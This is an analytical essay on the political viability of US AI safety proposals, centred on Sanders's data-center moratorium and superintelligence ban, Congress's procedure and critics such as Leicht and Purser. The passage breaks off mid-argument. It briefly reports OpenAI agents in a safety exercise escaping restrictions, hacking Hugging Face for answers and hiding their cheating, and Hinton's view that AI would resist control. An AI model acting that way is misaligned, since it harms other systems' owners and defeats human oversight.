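# The Political Viability of AI Safety Positions and the Influence of the Public Figures Who Back Them

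## What is in dispute, and how a position on AI becomes policy in the United States

An AI safety position is a policy stance meant to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These positions range from requiring companies to disclose how they test their systems to permanently banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. In the United States, senators, scientists and heads of AI companies now publicly argue for such positions, and observers disagree about how much these well-known backers influence government policy. Some argue that a prominent backer makes a strict rule politically possible. Others argue that popular figures often lack power inside their own parties and that their support can make a cause easier to dismiss.

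Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator, is the natural test case. He is an independent who sits with the Democrats, has run for president twice and is one of the best-known politicians in the country. On September 3, 2026, he announced a bill to ban superintelligence. No prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He also wants the Democrats who may run for president in 2028 to take a position. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said, as Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. They had been reluctant to do so when reporters asked nearly 20 of them about his earlier demand that AI companies stop building machines humans cannot control. Only one gave a direct answer, and almost none criticized the demand, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge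 on Bernie's push to pause AI*.

Many of the same people released AI plans in September, after several AI executives called for more government oversight. The plans mostly asked for less than Sanders had. Colvin (2026) reported in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, called for third-party oversight and more transparency. Either camp can cite this record as support. Perhaps Sanders has made it politically risky for a Democrat to attack a pause, or perhaps nobody with a serious chance of the nomination will follow him.

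### Six positions, from disclosure to a ban

Part of the disagreement comes from treating "AI safety" as one thing that politicians are for or against. Advocates make at least six separate demands, which rank roughly as follows, from least to most strict.

1. Disclosure. Developers must report how they test and secure their models, and what goes wrong. In October 2026 Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five companies for information of this kind, including cases of AI tools acting in ways their designers did not intend, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). That was a request, with no law behind it.
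2. Independent testing. Someone other than the developer checks the model. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts plans a federal bill to have outside experts evaluate leading models against safety standards. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed state legislation on independent assessments and audits in September 2026, as Beeton (2026) recounts in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*.
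3. Licensing. A developer needs the government's approval before releasing a model. Representative Ro Khanna of California wants a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft, with criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model.
4. A data-center moratorium, which is a temporary ban on building the large computing sites that AI needs. As of late October 2026 New York was the only state to have passed one, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*.
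5. A pause, which is a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Michigan Senate seat in November, campaigned for one.
6. A ban on superintelligence, with no end date.

The fourth place is debatable. A moratorium lets a company train whatever it likes on the computers it already has, so an AI developer might well prefer it to licensing, though a county counting on the tax revenue would not.

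Actual bills also combine these positions. The one by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, contains licensing, a pause and a ban. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", as Sanders's office calls it in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

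The bill's definition of superintelligence matters as much as its penalties. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts as superintelligence any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test is broader than the usual meaning of the word because it includes systems that only equal people. A senator might accept federal approval before release and still vote against the bill because the definition includes "match".

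Some groups that share Sanders's worry have already split along these lines. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told reporters that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for pushing Congress to act, but he declined to endorse the ban and asked for a "more measured approach".

Political viability is the chance that a proposal can be adopted and kept, given the people who can block it. Each position needs a separate estimate because those people differ. California can require audits with the approval of its legislature and governor. A federal license needs an agency that only Congress can create, and a worldwide ban needs China's agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, but that objection has little force against a disclosure rule.

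### How a bill becomes federal law, and who can stop it

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. President Donald Trump, a Republican, has a term that runs until January 2029. He has called warnings about AI a hoax and said he is the only guardrail the technology needs. For the next two years, any federal AI bill will have to pass a Democratic Congress and either avoid or override his veto.

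Introducing a bill is the easy part, because any member of Congress can do it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) calls what follows "rarely predictable". Many bills skip or repeat stages, but the usual order is as follows.

A bill goes first to a committee. Its chair largely decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a vote, and most bills never get either. The majority party picks the chairs, and in the Senate it has historically given seniority the most weight, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. National popularity counts for little in that choice. Chairs can also investigate, and most House chairs can issue subpoenas alone, while most Senate committees need the agreement of the senior minority member or a committee vote to issue them.

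A bill that leaves committee needs floor time, and the majority's leaders control the schedule. The Senate majority leader will be Chuck Schumer of New York, whom Senate Democrats kept as their leader on December 1. Schumer has said his priorities will include protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers, which is a narrower aim than a pause.

In the House, a simple majority then passes the bill. In the Senate, 60 of the 100 senators must vote to end debate before most bills can come to a vote, so 41 senators can block a bill that the majority supports, a tactic called the filibuster. Greene (2026) notes in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that Democrats will hold 56 seats. That leaves them four votes short even if they all agree, and there is no sign that they agree on AI.

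The Senate can get around the 60-vote rule in two ways. Bills on taxes and spending can pass with a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation, but the procedure strictly limits what they can contain. A tax on data centers might qualify, while a licensing system for AI models probably would not. A simple majority could also set a new precedent that abolishes the filibuster, a step senators call the nuclear option. Mesa (2026) reports in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* that Schumer has refused since the election to say whether he would abolish it.

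Abolishing the filibuster would change less than its supporters hope, at least for now, because the president could still veto any bill that both chambers passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Senate Democrats need four Republicans to end debate and eleven to override Trump. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) argues that, because of the veto, even sweeping changes to Senate rules might have no effect on the party's agenda until 2029. The next president may not be friendlier to regulation either. According to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Vice President JD Vance, a leading possible Republican candidate, thinks heavy regulation could hand China the advantage, and he said AI executives' requests for oversight felt like a "Trojan horse".

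### Other routes

A president finds it harder to veto a bill that the government needs, so Democrats could insert AI rules into one of the routine bills that Congress passes every year, such as those that fund agencies. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, mentioned this route to Reuters in November and said the probability of AI legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". He also thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome presidential opposition. Opponents of AI rules can also attach their own language to must-pass bills.

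A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies without going through Congress, but the order cannot create a new crime or a new department, and the next president can revoke it. Trump issued one against state AI regulation in December 2025. Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Bruce Schneier say in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that the order "neutered" the states by telling the administration to sue those that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. That word is too strong, because Newsom signed new AI bills nine months later and New York passed its moratorium. Full preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject, would normally take an act of Congress.

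The remaining route is state law, which is not subject to the Senate's 60-vote rule or the president's veto. Governors can also issue their own orders. On September 18, Newsom signed one to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies and for "kill switches" that let developers shut their systems down. Newsom and Shapiro both conceded that a state has limited power over a global technology.

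Voluntary commitments do not require a vote. According to Sanders's office, Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would halt development if their systems became too advanced for them to operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. His office says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments. That is an opponent's judgment, and OpenAI did temporarily pause some training in the summer of 2026. But a company usually decides for itself when its promise applies, which is Casar's objection to voluntary commitments in general. Before he turned to a ban, Sanders asked the heads of the three companies to pause voluntarily. In his August letter, first published in Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), he warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not, but the vote counts above gave them reason to doubt the warning.

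### Popularity, attention, power and influence

People who argue about well-known backers tend to conflate popularity, attention, institutional power and effect on outcomes. Popularity is favorable opinion among voters. Attention is how many people notice what someone says. Institutional power is an officeholder's ability to set agendas, move or block bills, or issue orders. A person can have a good deal of all three without changing an outcome.

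A person can easily have public support or attention without gaining formal power. In the contest for Senate leader, polls showed that Democratic voters preferred Schumer's challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, and Sanders also backed Van Hollen. Schumer won because only senators could vote, and they voted in secret. Jacob Coxon held no office, but when he resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September, his post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives drew 176 million views.

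Influence, in the sense that matters for policy, is the difference a person makes to an outcome compared with what would have happened without them. In symbols:

influence = P(policy | the person acts) − P(policy | the person does not act)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state had a 60 percent chance of passing an audit law and a famous senator's support raised it to 65 percent. The support added five percentage points, though the senator's supporters will claim a victory if the law passes. An endorsement can also lower the chance of passage by driving away votes the bill needs. Even if a law would have passed anyway, support can affect when it passes or how strict it is.

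Nobody observes the second term, the world in which the person kept quiet, so people rely on timing. If others moved after a senator spoke, they conclude that the senator moved them. This goes wrong most often with politicians who join a rising trend. Mills and Curi reported that posts on X mentioning technology nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October 2026 among 21 possible Democratic contenders for 2028. The count came from work for a nonprofit that wants tech regulation, and it covers subjects such as phone bans in schools, but the direction is clear enough. Anyone who spoke up about AI in the spring had more company by the fall, whatever they had said. Skilled politicians also choose causes that are about to grow, and observers remember who spoke early on an issue that took off but forget that person's early statements on issues that went nowhere.

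Axios credits Sanders with a history of "shaping the debate over AI" on this kind of evidence. Late in 2025 he was the first member of Congress to back a data-center moratorium, and most Democrats who were asked about it rejected the idea. By the following summer, candidates in both parties were calling for state-level pauses. Since Sanders was first, he wasn't copying his colleagues, but he and they may have been responding to the same voters at different speeds. In a Fox News poll from those months, 70 percent opposed an AI data center in their community.

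Cause and effect are even harder to separate in September 2026. Sanders announced his ban on the 3rd, Coxon resigned on the 8th, and a wave of proposals followed. The replies to Coxon's post are better evidence of influence than the dates. Within a day, at least 22 elected officials replied directly to the post, calling for laws to regulate AI. Coxon can fairly be credited with prompting some of those statements, though the officials may already have held those opinions. Newsom announced the signing of two AI safety bills the day after the resignation, which Beeton presents as part of the scramble to respond. Coxon's post may have affected when Newsom signed the bills and how the press release was worded, but it played no part in their passage through the legislature.

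## The case that well-known backers make AI safety politically viable

People who credit Sanders with changing AI policy can't observe what would have happened without him either, so they argue from what a famous backer can do that an obscure one can't. They say many politicians worry about AI but don't want to be the first to say that it could end human life, because they might look foolish and the industry might fund their opponents. An 85-year-old senator with a national following can take that risk for them. Reporters cover what he says, scientists get a hearing through him, hesitant colleagues see that he survived politically, and Congress already has a bill on file when an accident frightens the public. This can all happen even if his bill never leaves committee.

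The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act*, from the spring of 2026, makes this case confidently. It argues that the country needed a leader who was willing to look like a Luddite or an enemy of business, and that Sanders had become that leader. It predicts that he could reshape the debate over AI as he had reshaped the one over income inequality. The comparison also suggests a limit to his influence, since Sanders got Democrats talking about free college, Medicare for All and wealth taxes, but none of them is federal law.

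### How Sanders came to the issue

Sanders first approached AI as a jobs issue. In a 2025 interview mostly about unemployment and inequality, he mentioned that some very knowledgeable people feared humans would lose control of the technology, but he presented this as their worry more than his own.

Other famous people soon asked for much more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize winner who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI; Prince Harry; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None of these three could introduce a bill, and more than ten months passed before a prominent American politician proposed such a prohibition.

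Sanders and Hinton appeared together at Georgetown University on November 18, 2025. *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* (Combs, 2025) led with jobs and the lack of regulation. Hinton also told the audience why he expects AI systems to resist control. He said a system that can set its own intermediate goals will try to stay in existence because it can't finish its task otherwise. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported that he also expects such a system to seek more control, as politicians do when they find they need power to act on good intentions.

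Afterward Sanders listed seven groups of questions for Congress in a Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. Whether AI threatens human control of the planet came last, after jobs, privacy, teenagers' AI companions, electricity use and robot soldiers.

He still mixed these concerns in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a national halt to building data centers. The halt would end only after Congress passed laws to limit the centers' environmental harm, hold down utility bills, prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public. But the sponsors' justification was partly about AI itself. Their announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quoted the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all said in the previous few months that they would like to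 slow down, or would if others did.

Extinction was the main subject by April 29, when Sanders hosted a 75-minute panel, livestreamed from the Capitol, with two researchers based in North America and two in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). The North American researchers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Sanders said that the companies were building "a runaway train with no brakes" and that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the threat. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. All four panelists agreed that such warnings were not exaggerated, and Tegmark thought the risk was higher than Hinton's estimate, Broadband Breakfast reported. The panel included no skeptic, so viewers heard little of the case against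 the panelists' views.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the event by posting that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs that also published a transcript. The event was a success if influence is measured by attention. But Sanders wanted cooperation with China, and he had prompted a senior official to argue publicly against it.

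During a safety exercise in July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find answers to their assignment. Sanders cited the incident when he announced the superintelligence ban on September 3.

### The September briefing

Sanders then invited senators to a private briefing on September 16. His letter cited a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue," he wrote (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The announced speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Senators could therefore question someone who had studied an actual failure, in addition to hearing forecasts from Hinton and Tegmark.

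A photo caption in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) confirms that the briefing took place at the Capitol as planned. News coverage names the speakers but not the senators who came. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, calls the event bipartisan, but that doesn't show how many Republicans attended. Tegmark told Cirrone that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, though he is not a neutral judge, since he campaigns on the issue and had just spoken at the briefing. He also said he wanted an "FDA for AI", a regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which is closer to licensing than to a ban.

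A week later Sanders and Casar released their bill, and the news reports named no senator except Sanders as a sponsor. On the eve of the briefing, Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut were already pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The Senate Commerce Committee was also holding bipartisan talks, and OpenAI was the most supportive of the companies, though Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found little agreement in Congress as a whole. Both efforts began before the briefing. It may have made some senators more receptive, but there is no public evidence of that.

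### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The sponsors' September 3 summary described a ban on systems that merely match people. The bill text they released on September 23 appears narrower. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The text also keeps the separate test for systems that could disempower humanity.

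The pause applies to "advanced AI", which the sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But the threshold depends only on the amount of computation used in training, so the pause would seem to cover a very large model for drug discovery.

Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and could not end until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed. The president nominates department heads and the Senate confirms them, so either could prolong the pause by doing nothing. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, in addition to approvals for individual systems.

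The department would monitor the most capable models from development onward, with advice from a board of outside experts. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions, as Roll Call reported. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. Which reading is right matters a great deal, because a strict ban on deception might cover models that companies already have. The OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating in July, according to Axios.

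The sponsors compare the maximum sentence of 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also draw on arms control for the bill's international provisions, which would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Sanders noted that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan wanted a treaty, whereas Trump told the United Nations that same week that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

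Cappelletti reported that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who spoke only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Neither company endorsed the ban, but employees' support for a law that could send their own managers to prison is harder to dismiss than another petition from outside the industry.

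### What a famous sponsor adds

Press coverage is the easiest benefit to demonstrate. The Associated Press got the bill in advance and interviewed Sanders about it, and other outlets ran the AP's story. Fox Business, whose audience is not known for supporting Sanders, put the employees' endorsement in its headline (Betz, 2026, *Employees at AI companies back Bernie Sanders bill cracking down on development*). The employees could have issued a statement without a senator, but it would probably have reached fewer people. Sanders also needed them. The New Republic reported that he had been urging skeptics inside the tech industry to speak up, hoping they would be more credible than he was.

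A backer can also make a position safer for others to hold. Supporters of the bill say Sanders has brought a ban on superintelligence inside the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without being treated as extreme. His adviser Faiz Shakir told The New Republic that the obstacle is money. AI companies have let everyone know that they will come after politicians who oppose them, he said, and Democrats fear losing their primaries. If Sanders defies the industry and keeps his seat, others may conclude that they can too. But his example may not apply to them, because few have his national following or a state as friendly as Vermont.

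The New Republic saw the clearest sign of his impact in Governors JB Pritzker of Illinois and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had become less supportive of data centers, though it acknowledged that opposition to data centers had begun before he took up the issue. In the same article, Shakir explained the governors' retreat differently: "They underestimated the public anger."

Sanders's reputation may matter most with the left. Some of the industry's critics regard talk of human extinction as advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful. They find it harder to suspect Sanders of this, since he has spent his career attacking billionaires. When he says the danger is real, he gives his followers what political scientists call an elite cue, a signal from someone they trust about which position to take. Conservatives need that signal from somebody else. In mid-September Sanders attended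 a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, who had already joined him in opposing data centers.

Sanders's office gives scientists access that they would struggle to get alone. A senator can host Tegmark and Hinton in the Capitol and write to every colleague about it. Between April and September, Sanders moved from a public webcast to a private session for lawmakers. Supporters can reasonably call that progress, and he didn't need to control a committee to achieve it.

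The last way well-known backers can help is by having a bill ready before a disaster, because legislators who want to respond quickly are likely to use a text that already exists. Drafting takes time. Sanders had only a summary when he announced the ban on September 3, and the text followed 20 days later, by which time several possible presidential candidates had published their own plans. If a worse incident happens in 2027, the definitions and penalties will be ready. But other texts will be ready too, including the one that Hawley and Blumenthal were pushing in September, and a frightened Congress might well prefer a bill with a sponsor from each party.

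### Asking for a ban and settling for less

Many supporters would be content with a weaker law. They think advocates should propose the bill they want and then negotiate down to one that can pass, since anyone who opens with a compromise will have to compromise again.

A simple model shows when an advocate gains by opening with an extreme demand. Suppose federal AI rules range from 0, for no rule, to 10, for a ban, and the senator with the deciding vote prefers a 3 and dislikes a rule that is too strict as much as one that is equally too weak. If the only choice is between a bill and nothing, that senator will accept anything below 6. An advocate who opens at 10 and comes down to 5 therefore gets 5, while one who opens at 3 gets 3 at best.

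Opening with a large demand to win a compromise works only if the senator has no other bill to vote for. If someone else offers a weaker bill, the senator will prefer it to the compromise, and the advocate gains nothing from the opening demand. Sanders was in roughly this position in September. Republican Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said he was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and the majority leader, John Thune, on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Semafor reported that support for it was growing behind the scenes while progressives were "laying down their markers". Sanders could not stop the committee from writing a narrower bill than his.

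Opening with a strong demand can still help indirectly, by making companies afraid of what happens if they refuse every compromise. They might accept a weaker measure now to avoid a much stronger one later. But they would have to believe the stronger measure could pass, which is hard while Trump can veto it.

The March bill on data centers was better designed for bargaining. According to its official title, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from AI. Every month without a safety law would then cost the companies money, giving them a reason to lobby for one. Congress would have to pass the moratorium first, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. Local and state moratoria can put some of the same pressure on companies without Congress.

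Negotiating down also requires supporters who will accept the result. Sanders could drop the ban and the pause from the superintelligence bill and keep the new department, the charters and the requirement for approval before release. That would still be much stricter than anything in the bipartisan talks. But supporters who believe superintelligence would kill everyone may see little value in licensing it, and could turn against a sponsor who compromised.

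### How much supporters expect

Few supporters expect the ban to pass. Many who welcomed it in September said they hoped it would build agreement that Congress must do something. Some wished it had a Republican cosponsor or put more weight on the international ban. Others doubted the definition because a regulator might not recognize a system capable of disempowering humanity until it was too late to enforce the law.

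The New Republic was just as cautious about the data-center bill, giving it little chance of passing. It said that, for the moment, Sanders was trying to start a conversation more than to enact a law. He has succeeded in that, but it is a much lower standard than political viability. The superintelligence bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it.

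## The case that well-known backers cannot deliver and may do harm

Skeptics conclude from the same vote counts that Sanders is wasting his supporters' time or even doing harm. They argue that strict bills from popular outsiders will fail. They also argue that these bills do harm, either by passing in a bad form or by making better laws harder to pass. People often conflate the two claims, but the first can be true without the second, because most failed bills hurt nobody.

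In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, argues at length that well-known backers cannot deliver and may do harm. He wrote the essay a week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-center bill in March 2026, and he argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge is kinder to Sanders in *Pausing isn't policy*, a shorter essay in Asterisk. She recalls that Sanders wrote to Reagan about the danger of nuclear war in 1982, when he was mayor of Burlington. She thinks his fear of AI is just as sincere, but she objects to his remedy.

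### Can the populist left and right win the center?

Leicht's argument begins with who supports a pause. Ideas that moderates in both parties agree on often become law, but he thinks moderates take it as a warning when Sanders agrees with Hawley or Bannon. He argues that such coalitions rarely win 60 senators, citing a cap on credit card interest rates and direct cash payments during inflation, which appealed to both ends of Congress but made no progress.

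Two failed ideas are weak evidence, because most bills die in committee whoever sponsors them. Leicht would need to show that bills backed by both populist wings die more often than others. He also supplies the best counterexample. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, gave much of the credit to popular opposition voiced by Bannon and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. He answers that people can easily unite to stop a law because they don't have to agree on a replacement. That distinction is fair, and it counts against Sanders, whose proposals all require Congress to pass legislation.

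Populists sometimes find partners in the center. Hawley worked with Mark Warner of Virginia, a moderate Democrat, on a bill to track job losses from AI, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. But that bill would only collect information. Asked about the data-center moratorium, Hawley said its sponsors were getting at a "real concern", which expressed sympathy but did not commit him to vote for it.

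### Do moderates gain by attacking a pause?

Leicht also predicted that the moratorium would become a convenient target for lawmakers who want to regulate AI without seeming hostile to technology, since condemning the most extreme proposal is an easy way to show that they aren't. Warner and Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania condemned the moratorium within hours.

By August, however, the likely Democratic presidential candidates were not following Bernie Sanders in demanding a pause on AI development. Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, found that the nearest thing to a critic of his demand was Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, who said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" About half of the people Otterbein and Thompson asked did not reply. Meanwhile, two Republican nominees, Mike Rogers for the Senate in Michigan and Stacy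 Garrity for governor in Pennsylvania, backed pauses on new data centers.

Leicht had assumed that a politician could attack a moratorium with little political risk, but that stopped being true as voters turned against data centers. When the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025, people mostly dismissed the idea "out of hand", its policy director, Mitch Jones, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Within months, other groups had signed on and Sanders was promoting it.

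Still, nobody in the August survey embraced a halt to AI development, and those who avoided the question can't be counted as supporters. That month Leicht told ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter and podcast, that many lawmakers in both parties were "still hiding" and would choose a position after the midterms. The denunciations he predicted could still come in 2027, when some of those lawmakers might have to vote.

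### Who would write the details?

If the votes did appear, they would come from people worried about jobs, electricity bills, the environment and the power of big technology companies, as well as from people worried about extinction. Leicht argues that the other groups all have bigger lobbies and more voters, so they would win whenever the groups' aims conflicted. Congress might pass a pause without the ban on chip exports, or restrict the release of new models while letting companies develop them internally.

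Purser thinks this had already happened in the March bill. Besides the protections for jobs and utility bills, its conditions for ending the moratorium include government review of AI products before release, a community veto over data centers, an end to subsidies for them and a requirement to use union labor. In Asterisk, she called the result a "progressive policy grab bag". She also thinks the bill defines AI data centers too broadly. The definition covers any site that uses more than 20 megawatts and delivers at least 20 kilowatts to each rack of computers, which includes some ordinary cloud-computing centers.

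Purser drew part of her evidence from Bernie Sanders's own publicity. *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, which his Senate office published in February, started with land, water and electricity. A reader objected that she had relied on an old statement. In March, the office presented the bill in its first line as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Purser replied that the bill's requirements still focused heavily on labor and resources.

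The reader was right about the emphasis. Mother Jones (2026) noted that the bill dealt with AI safety as a whole, unlike many of the state moratoria, and Jones, an environmental ally, said Sanders's focus on that made sense to him. The superintelligence bill in September gave safety advocates still more of what they wanted. But neither bill tests Leicht's prediction, which is about the bargaining that would follow, because sponsors can put whatever they like in a bill that nobody is negotiating over.

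A better test came in mid-2026, when Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, the industry would have gotten preemption of many state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran ads against Trahan. Leicht explains in *The Flood* that these groups had allied with unions, child-safety campaigners and populists to defend state laws, and that most of those allies would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow safety rules.

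So the allies did limit what safety groups could accept, as Leicht had warned. The groups also had their own reason to wait, because they expected a better offer later. Leicht, who liked the draft, concedes that this was not unreasonable and that the bill would probably have failed anyway. With Democrats about to take Congress, waiting looks more promising than it did in the summer.

### A national pause without a treaty

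Leicht's most serious objection is that a pause in the United States alone could leave the world less safe than no pause. He thinks AI has so far developed in unusually lucky conditions, because the supply of computing power limits how fast it can advance, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If America stopped, he argues, the chips, money and researchers would eventually gather somewhere beyond the reach of American voters.

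Only an enforceable treaty would prevent this, and a single country that refused to sign could become a haven for AI companies. Negotiating a treaty would take far longer than passing a domestic law. Leicht doubts that politicians with a majority for a pause and a presidential primary coming up would wait for one. He thinks they would pass the pause and promise to deal with other countries later.

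The superintelligence bill follows the sequence he feared. Roll Call reported that the bill's pause would begin at once and that the new AI department would work with the State Department to pursue international agreements.

Purser expects an American moratorium to move data center construction to countries with weaker environmental rules, and she cites Singapore as a precedent. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, but construction continued elsewhere in the region, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon committing billions of dollars across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. However, Singapore could not stop anyone from shipping chips to Malaysia, while the United States has considerable control over the supply of the most advanced chips.

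The reader who criticized her use of the February statement made a similar point in the comments at Asterisk, writing that the March bill's export controls on chips made it "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". The bill would ban exports of advanced American AI chips and computing hardware to any country without laws to protect humanity from AI risks, protect workers and protect the environment. The reader added that American leverage over chips would shrink whatever Washington did, that China was already trying as hard as it could to catch up, and that experts thought it was still years away from doing so. Purser conceded that the proposal would slow AI development at least marginally if it could pass, but asked why the United States should use its shrinking lead in chips to press American labor and environmental priorities on other countries. The reader answered that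 the bill's conditions for exports list AI safety and existential risks first.

The reader's point about export controls weakens the claim that companies could simply move their data centers abroad, but it doesn't settle how long the controls would work. They wouldn't affect advanced chips already overseas, and Leicht expects supply chains to move over time. A pause could help if a treaty arrived before foreign chipmakers caught up, but backfire if it came afterward. The condition on labor and environmental laws also makes the bill harder to defend, because few countries would meet it today and the ban would hit American allies along with China.

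The prospects for a treaty were poor in September, when China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) suggested that Beijing might change its position if Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Chinese government still opposed a slowdown in November, but *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) found that Chinese technology and policy circles were skeptical of the idea without having rejected it.

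Supporters of a pause also reject Leicht's premise that current conditions are lucky, since nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. They argue that if it would escape anyone's control, it hardly matters which country builds it first, and even a few months' delay is worth having. Some expect national security officials to insist on an international agreement before any American pause took effect. For that to happen, the movement would have to be strong enough to get a pause through Congress but too weak to stop officials from delaying it.

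### What harm can a failed bill do?

The two halves of Leicht's case pull against each other. Let *p* be the chance that a bill passes, *E* its effect on safety if it passes and *F* its effect if it fails, both compared with never proposing the bill. Then:

expected effect = p × E + (1 − p) × F

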